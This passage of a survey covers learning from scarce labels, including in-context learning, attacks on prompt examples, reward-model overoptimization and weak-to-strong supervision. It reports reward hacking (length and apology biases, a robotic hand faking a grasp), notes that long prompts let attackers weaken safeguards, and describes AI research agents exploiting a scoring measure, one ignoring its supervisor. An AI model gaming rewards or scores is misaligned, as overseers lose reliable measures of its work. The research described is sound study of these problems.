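The last row of the table shows the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. They tune both pretrained models with each technique and have the resulting four models vote on every unlabeled image. If three predict "healthy" and one predicts "cancer", the pseudo-label is 75% healthy and 25% cancer. They count votes instead of averaging probabilities because some models are much more confident than others and would dominate the average. They then train a fresh copy of one pretrained model on all the pseudo-labels,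 with no confidence threshold.

Self-training with several models beat labels alone by 5 to 10 points on average, while self-training with a single model gained nothing overall. The benefit seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes, which limits confirmation bias. But part of it may come from what CLIP and DINOv2 learn from each other, and a vote among the four tuned models might capture some of that without further training. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) also treats adapting pretrained models as a problem of learning from unreliable labels.

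The eye-disease test comes closest to the radiologists' situation. With LoRA and 200 labels in total, voting raised CLIP's accuracy from 35.4% to 38.9% but lowered DINOv2's from 40.7% to 39.2%. With 400 labels, it raised CLIP's accuracy by 8.9 points and DINOv2's by 4.5. None of these tests involved a change of hospital or camera. The WILDS experiments did, and the similar Noisy Student method clearly helped on only two of those datasets.

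## How reliable is learning from examples in a prompt?

A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains the film review "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative", then "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive", and finally "Amazing" with no label. The model predicts the next word, so its answer is whichever label, "Positive" or "Negative", it gives the higher probability.

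The two labeled reviews are the support set and "Amazing" is the query. Fine-tuning on the two reviews would change the model's weights, whereas in-context learning needs only a new prompt for each task, so one model can serve many tasks. The radiologists could use this method to sort written scan reports after labeling only a handful. But details that hardly matter in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples, can change the model's answers.

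### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four labeled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy varied less in larger models, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

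An order of prompt examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% with a GPT-2 model of 0.8 billion.

Most bad orders made the model give nearly every text the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without extra labels. They had the model write new examples, discarded the labels it wrote for them, and preferred orders that made its predicted labels for those examples most evenly split, as measured by entropy. With the 0.8-billion-weight model, this raised average accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%. The method could mislead the radiologists, though, because it prefers an equal split even when one class is much rarer.

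### Biased predictions and calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced much of this instability to three biases in GPT-3. The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews followed by one negative one, a GPT-3 model labeled almost 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. The bias toward common words appeared on a test with 14 equally frequent topics, where GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

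These biases can make one example worse than none. Accuracy on the 14 topics fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model kept repeating the example's label. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) also found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on the example chosen.

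Zhao and colleagues correct the bias by measuring it on an input that contains no information. When they replaced "Amazing" with "N/A" in the prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although neither label fits better than the other. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and picks the label with the largest result:

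$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose the model gives a review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The ratios are 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction raises the threshold for a positive label from 50% to 61.8%.

Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it less variable. But Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still differed widely with the order of the examples after calibration. Calibration moves the threshold for labeling a review positive, which can't help if a different order also changes how the model ranks the reviews from least to most positive.

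### Formatting

Even the punctuation around the examples can affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing, and whether a multiple-choice option appears as "(A)" or "[A]". They tested several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for one LLaMA-2 model was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

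The prompt format can also change which of two models looks better. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different format. A paper that compares models using only one format may therefore rank them incorrectly.

### Do the labels matter?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Accuracy or a similar score usually fell by no more than 5 points, and the average drop in classification was 2.6 points.

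Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text in the usual way. The examples evidently helped by showing which labels exist, what the texts are like and how to format an answer, even when they paired texts with the wrong labels.

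*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) seems to contradict this. It flipped the labels in the prompts, so that every positive review had the label "negative" and vice versa, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%.

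Both results can be right because the labels and the models differed. In a task with two classes, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so they show no consistent pattern. Flipped labels consistently show the opposite of the usual meaning. Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong, but on models that were small or behaved like small ones in this respect.

A calculation shows how the two factors could combine. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" means praise, and each example doubles or halves these odds. Sixteen random labels mostly cancel out, which leaves the odds near 1,000 to 1. Sixteen flipped labels divide the odds by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, which makes them about 66 to 1 in favor of the flipped meaning. If a weaker model learns less from each example and divides the odds by only 1.2, they are still about 54 to 1 in favor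 of the usual meaning after sixteen flipped labels.

By this account, a better learner is easier to mislead with wrong labels, just as more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, can make a model less likely to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, while its instruction-tuned versions never did clearly worse than guessing. But *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that flipped labels affected larger models more than smaller ones, with or without instruction tuning.

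### Newer models and longer prompts

The order of examples still matters in newer models, but much less than it did in 2021. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5. For each task, they took ten sets of examples and tried ten orders of each. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 points when they reordered the examples and 2.3 points when they used different ones. In 2021, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on film reviews. The comparison is rough because the newer tests used other tasks and at least eight examples instead of four.

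Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. For GPT-5 nano, the order of examples mattered slightly more than the choice of examples, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.0 points. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

A team can find a nearly optimal order for the examples in a prompt by trying up to 128 orders on about 250 labeled texts, but a team with few labels rarely has that many to spare. The best order for one set of math problems was no better than a random order on another set.

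Current models can take hundreds of examples in a prompt, and in classification, order matters less when there are many examples. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, confirmed this earlier finding by comparing five random orders of the same examples. But on math problems and detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, the differences in performance between orders grew as they added examples, up to the maximum of 128. The researchers suggest that order matters here because the model learns a procedure from the examples step by step. An ordering method based on this idea avoids abrupt changes of topic and improved results by up to 5.4 points on a math task with 64 examples.

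Adding worked solutions to the prompt didn't help every model. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights but no special training for reasoning, sometimes got worse at math as Chung and colleagues added examples. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that reasons in writing before it answers, improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry when the number of examples rose from 16 to 128. Choosing examples similar to the query helped with sorting bank customers' questions but not with geometry, where similar-looking problems can need different methods.

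The old bias toward later examples may still exist inside models that no longer show it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve examples didn't change a model's average preference for the right answer. The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the prompt counts, still gave more weight to later examples, but other components counteracted this. Reordering could still have changed the model's preference on individual prompts.

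Long prompts have room for unlabeled texts with pseudo-labels. *MAPLE* (2025) added such texts and found that accuracy was generally higher when the truly labeled examples came last, next to the query. This advantage shrank as the number of pseudo-labels grew, because the wrong ones had more influence. Long prompts also let attackers use very large numbers of examples to weaken a model's safeguards.

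### Learning linear functions from a prompt

It is hard to tell whether a language model learned a task from its prompt or already knew it from pretraining. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a small transformer, the type of network behind these models, on artificial problems instead of text. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of 20 random numbers and $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. The list $w$ also has 20 numbers, which stay the same within a prompt but change from one prompt to the next. The transformer has to predict $w\cdot x$ for a new $x$ using the pairs in the prompt, so its training is a form of meta-learning, in which it learns how to learn each new $w$ from examples.

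The standard solution is least squares, which picks the $\hat w$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \hat w\cdot x_i\big)^2$$

With 20 examples, this normally recovers $w$ exactly. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Even the best match among the 32 million different lists $w$ it saw in training would have given an error of about 0.2, so it must have learned a general method.

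The transformer remained accurate on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, each of the 20 numbers in an input kept the same sign across all the examples, while the signs in the query were random. With 40 examples, the error was still only 0.004. When Garg and colleagues multiplied the numbers in $w$ by three, the error was 0.03. But when they multiplied the inputs by three, it rose to 0.58, although least squares would still have had no error. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the error stopped falling after about ten examples. The transformer therefore behaves like least squares mainly on inputs similar to its training data.

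### Attacks on the examples

An attacker who can change one example may be able to control the answer. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved this for a transformer with a single layer and a simplified form of attention. Earlier work had shown that such a model learns to take one step of gradient descent from the examples. Leaving out a correction for how the inputs are distributed, its prediction from $M$ examples is

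$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

Suppose each input is a single number, all four examples have $x=1$ and $y=2$, and the query is also 1. The prediction is then 2. An attacker who wants a prediction of 10 can replace one label with 34, because $(2+2+2+34)/4 = 10$. The attacker can reach any other target the same way, and the altered example can have almost any input. Like the class averages of a prototypical network, this formula cannot discard an outlier. Ordinary least squares has a similar weakness.

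The theorem sets no limit on the size of the change and assumes that the attacker knows the model, the other examples and the query. Under similar conditions, Anwar and colleagues also attacked eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers, using prompts with 40 examples. Changing the input of one example usually brought the prediction close to the target, but attacks that changed only labels generally had to alter several.

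Adversarial training against attacks on three examples made models much more robust to attacks on seven, especially when the attacker changed inputs, and the models lost little accuracy on clean prompts. A short period of adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial training from the start. Longer prompts helped when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker altered a fixed share of the examples in the prompt.

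The attacks also cast doubt on the idea that transformers carry out least squares. If they did, attacks designed for least squares should work on transformers, and vice versa, but they transferred poorly. Attacks transferred poorly even between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. These models agreed on ordinary prompts but seem to have learned different methods, an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

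It isn't clear whether deeper models resist these attacks better. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from more layers in regression, whereas Li et al. (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers Against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper models were more robust in classification. Because the tasks differ, the two results don't directly conflict.

### Clean examples and an altered query

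An attacker may instead leave the examples alone and alter the query. Adversarial training is the usual defense, but repeating it for every task takes a lot of computation. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, showed that one round might be enough for many tasks. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained on many classification tasks with attacked queries. Given clean examples of a new task, this model can identify which features are robust for that task and rely on them.

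The proof makes strong assumptions, including that features have only two strengths, according to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers. The proof also guarantees only the average margin under attack, where a margin is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. If half of the queries have a margin of 3 and half have −1, the average is 1, but half of the answers are wrong.

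The follow-up proves a stronger result for transformers with more layers. Each class is now a bell-shaped cloud, and features can have any strength. If the features vary independently, the best weight for a feature with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is 0 without an attack and grows with the attacker's limit. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the weights are 1 and 10, and the classifier is right 92% of the time. It relies mostly on the second feature, which an attacker can easily reverse. If the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.51, accuracy falls to 1%. For this limit $\tau$ is 1, which changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.1. Accuracy under attack is then 69%, but accuracy on unaltered inputs drops to 85%.

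Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep transformer can get arbitrarily close to the best possible robust accuracy on a new task if it is adversarially trained on enough tasks and then given enough clean examples in the prompt. Ordinary training generally can't achieve this, even with unlimited data. To come equally close to the best possible result, the model needs only one example for ordinary predictions, but robust predictions require a number of examples that grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The proof assumes that new tasks have the same structure as the training tasks, apart from a rotation of the features, but real tasks rarely do.

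Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes not seen in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, barely above the 50% expected from always giving the same answer. No one has shown that the approach works at the scale of a modern language model.

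## What happens when the scarce labels are human judgments of AI outputs?

Suppose the radiologists want a language model to draft their scan reports. A scan has no single correct report, but a radiologist can read two drafts and pick the better one. Each judgment takes several minutes, so the team might collect a few hundred of them, while the model can write millions of drafts.

The usual solution is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. It gives each draft $y$ for a scan $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers the first draft:

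$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring draft, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. The team can then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring drafts more likely. A simpler option, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the model write $n$ drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

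*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system sees its reward on only a few of its attempts, or episodes, but has to learn from all of them. One approach is to use a reward model to fill in the missing rewards.

### Why a high score can mislead

As a language model is trained against a reward model, the drafts that the reward model has to score become less like the ones the radiologists compared, which came from the original language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift. But the changes a new scanner makes to images don't depend on the classifier's weaknesses, whereas this training favors whatever scores highest, including drafts that the reward model overrates. In this respect it works like a search for adversarial examples, even though nobody intends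 an attack.

A reward model may learn to reward length if the better drafts in its labeled pairs were usually longer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes such a case in legal reasoning. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

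### A curve that rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

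They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the language model's outputs have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. True quality then peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 drafts. Beyond that, a larger choice makes the chosen draft worse, and at $d = 4$ the whole gain has disappeared. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\ln d$ in place of the last $d$.

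Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to distribution shift, where a relation such as "longer is better" stops holding outside the range of the labeled data. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real, and true quality would keep rising.

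With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave a higher gold score and less overoptimization. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. The radiologists' few hundred comparisons would fall below the 2,000 threshold, though it comes from GPT-3 models and may be lower for newer ones.

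A common safeguard penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that starting point. The experiments also don't capture the fact that people sometimes prefer an output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

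### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can raise average quality by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

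where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 1$, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and 10,000 allow 4.5. Optimizing much beyond $K = \ln(pM)$ can't add to the gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

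In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. Peak quality grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts, and spreading 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might give better results. The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses that weren't compared, whereas a real reward model has to generalize to new text.

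Reward models trained on human judgments often generalize poorly. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that changing only the answer format of math problems could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the responses with a random word.

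One remedy is the importance weighting used in domain adaptation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during reinforcement learning and gives more weight to labeled responses that the current language model would be likely to write. This clearly improved summaries and chat responses without new labels. The weighting should help less once the language model writes text unlike any labeled response, as with scans from an unfamiliar scanner.

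Collecting new judgments during training addresses the shift directly. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting training into $k$ rounds with new labels for each adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

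### Pseudo-labels for missing judgments

Unlabeled pairs of responses are easy to generate, so several methods apply self-training to reward models. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) trains a reward model on the human comparisons, then uses it to pick the better response in each unlabeled pair. It computes the model's confidence from the scores and trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) pseudo-labels individual responses instead of pairs, marking each one good if its score exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise.

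Confirmation bias can make a reward model's mistakes worse. A model that has learned to favor length will label the longer of two drafts as better with high confidence, and training on those pseudo-labels will strengthen the mistake. *LEASE* (2024) keeps only pseudo-labels with high confidence and low uncertainty. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, recalibrates its confidence using only human labels and restarts the reward model from random weights before each new round. These steps can remove many random errors but are less likely to catch a preference for length that fits all the human labels.

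Pretraining may matter more than the details of the method. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards the model generates for itself. Success depended mostly on the model's abilities before this training began. Models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum were memorizing answers, and their written reasoning didn't support those answers.

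### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

More labels won't help if people can't judge the outputs at all, as might happen with a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a weak model on half of a dataset with correct labels, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on those labels. This is a form of pseudo-labeling in which the teacher is less capable than the student. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to get a performance ceiling for comparison.

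Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most effective remedy |
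|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Supervision in several steps, through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting human preferences for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences |

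A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a model with 75%, and looks for an explanation in what each has learned that the other hasn't.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student trains toward a mixture of the supervisor's probability $f_w(x)$ and its own current answer $\hat f(x)$, rounded to 0 or 1:

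$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 80% and the student's own answer is "false", the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$, so the student moves toward its own answer. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. The version tested rounds so that exactly half of each batch counts as "true", which suits the balanced datasets used but wouldn't suit detecting a rare disease.

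Reward modeling, the task closest to actual alignment work, still had the weakest results. The extra training on responses raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Combining it with stopping training at the best point raised PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point requires the correct labels, which a real team wouldn't have.

### Does the student copy its supervisor's errors?

A student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs that students were learning their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the supervisor's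 errors on at least 10% of the examples.

Larger students copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their strong models had no particular practice in predicting a small model's mistakes. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human text and may find it easy to predict what a person would say, mistakes included. The strong models had also probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, so their knowledge may have been easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and didn't train a language model against them, so the results don't show whether these reward models would withstand the optimization that Gao and colleagues studied.

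Later work supports the concern about copying. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels doesn't lead to the correct function even with unlimited data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found significant overfitting to wrong labels in math. Removing those labels left questions that were less useful for learning to solve hard ones. A two-stage method that improved both labels and questions reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of up to 100% for some models.

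### Tests under distribution shift

Burns and colleagues drew the training and test data for each task from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label damaged ones. For 11 of 19 types of damage, a student trained on those labels did worse than the supervisor. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student trains first on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one. But supervisors that share a bias will also agree on wrong labels, and RAVEN would then start by training on those labels.

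In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models in a similar way, training them on one preference dataset and testing them on others about the same quality, such as helpfulness. Students often did well on the original dataset and poorly on the others. In one case, the confidence loss produced a PGR of 1,537.5% on the original dataset but slightly negative transfer to another. PGR is divided by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so a value that high means the gap was close to zero.

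Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels distorts the student's pretrained features, much as ordinary fine-tuning can. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes changes in those features. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it was 2.6 points less accurate than its weak supervisor on a new dataset.

On one version of this problem, AI agents did much better than human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were also optimizing against a measure, and some exploited it. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer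 was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries.

Tests on other data are better evidence of what the agents' methods can do. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on math and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The method corrects weak labels with the strong model's own preferences, and those preferences were too faint on the production data to help much.

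## How can robustness be measured when labels are scarce?

Many of the differences reported in earlier sections are only a few percentage points. A team with 100 labels can rarely detect such a difference on its own data, and any labels it uses for testing are unavailable for training.

### How precise is a score from 100 labels?

Suppose the radiologists set aside 100 labeled scans for testing, and their detector gets 80 of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score $\bar s$ from $n$ examples:

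$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

This gives the standard error of 4 percentage points mentioned earlier. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this kind of interval is usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. For example, if a model gets all of 20 test scans right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about once in 20 tries. For 80 correct answers out of 100, a formula designed for small samples gives nearly the same interval as before, 71% to 87%. But if only 10 of the 100 scans show cancer and the detector finds 8 of them, the interval for the share of cancers it finds is 49% to 94%.

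The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave, because answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. If the 100 scans came from 20 patients and the detector got either all or none of each patient's scans right, the interval would widen from 8 points either way to about 18.

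### Comparing two models

Now suppose the team wants to know whether a semi-supervised model beats a supervised one. If it tests the models on separate sets of scans, the number of labels needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true accuracies and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For accuracies of 79% and 81%, each model needs about 6,300 labels.

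Testing both models on the same scans takes far fewer labels, because scans that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) works through a case where exactly one model is right on 10% of examples, the better model on 6% and the worse one on 4%. About 2,000 shared labels then give nearly 80% power. With 500 labels, power is only 25%, and statistically significant differences are on average 1.9 times the true difference. With 100 labels, and exactly one model still right on 10% of scans, a team could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

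Reported differences may be noise even when test sets are much larger. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

More test labels from the same hospitals wouldn't distinguish two models that do equally well there but differently elsewhere. To measure how large such differences can be, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst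 of 50 networks would typically differ by about 11 points on the pixelated versions. A network's score on ordinary photographs barely helped predict its score on damaged images.

Even after pretraining on 300 million images, networks that score alike on ordinary photographs can differ on altered ones. The scores of thirty networks that started from the same pretrained weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

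D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks with different random seeds to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not fully explain the difference. A team that trains one model and tests it only on familiar data therefore can't know whether its seed produced a model that works well on unfamiliar data.

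One way to look for this problem without labels is to compare the predictions of several models. Pairs of the ImageNet networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which show objects in unusual positions. The radiologists could train several detectors and count how often they disagree on the new hospital's scans. The radiologists could also erase the bright border from each scan and count how many predictions change. But detectors that all learned the same wrong rule would agree, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

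### Estimating accuracy without labels from the new hospital

Several methods use unlabeled data to estimate a model's accuracy after a distribution shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabeled data can be compatible with different accuracies.

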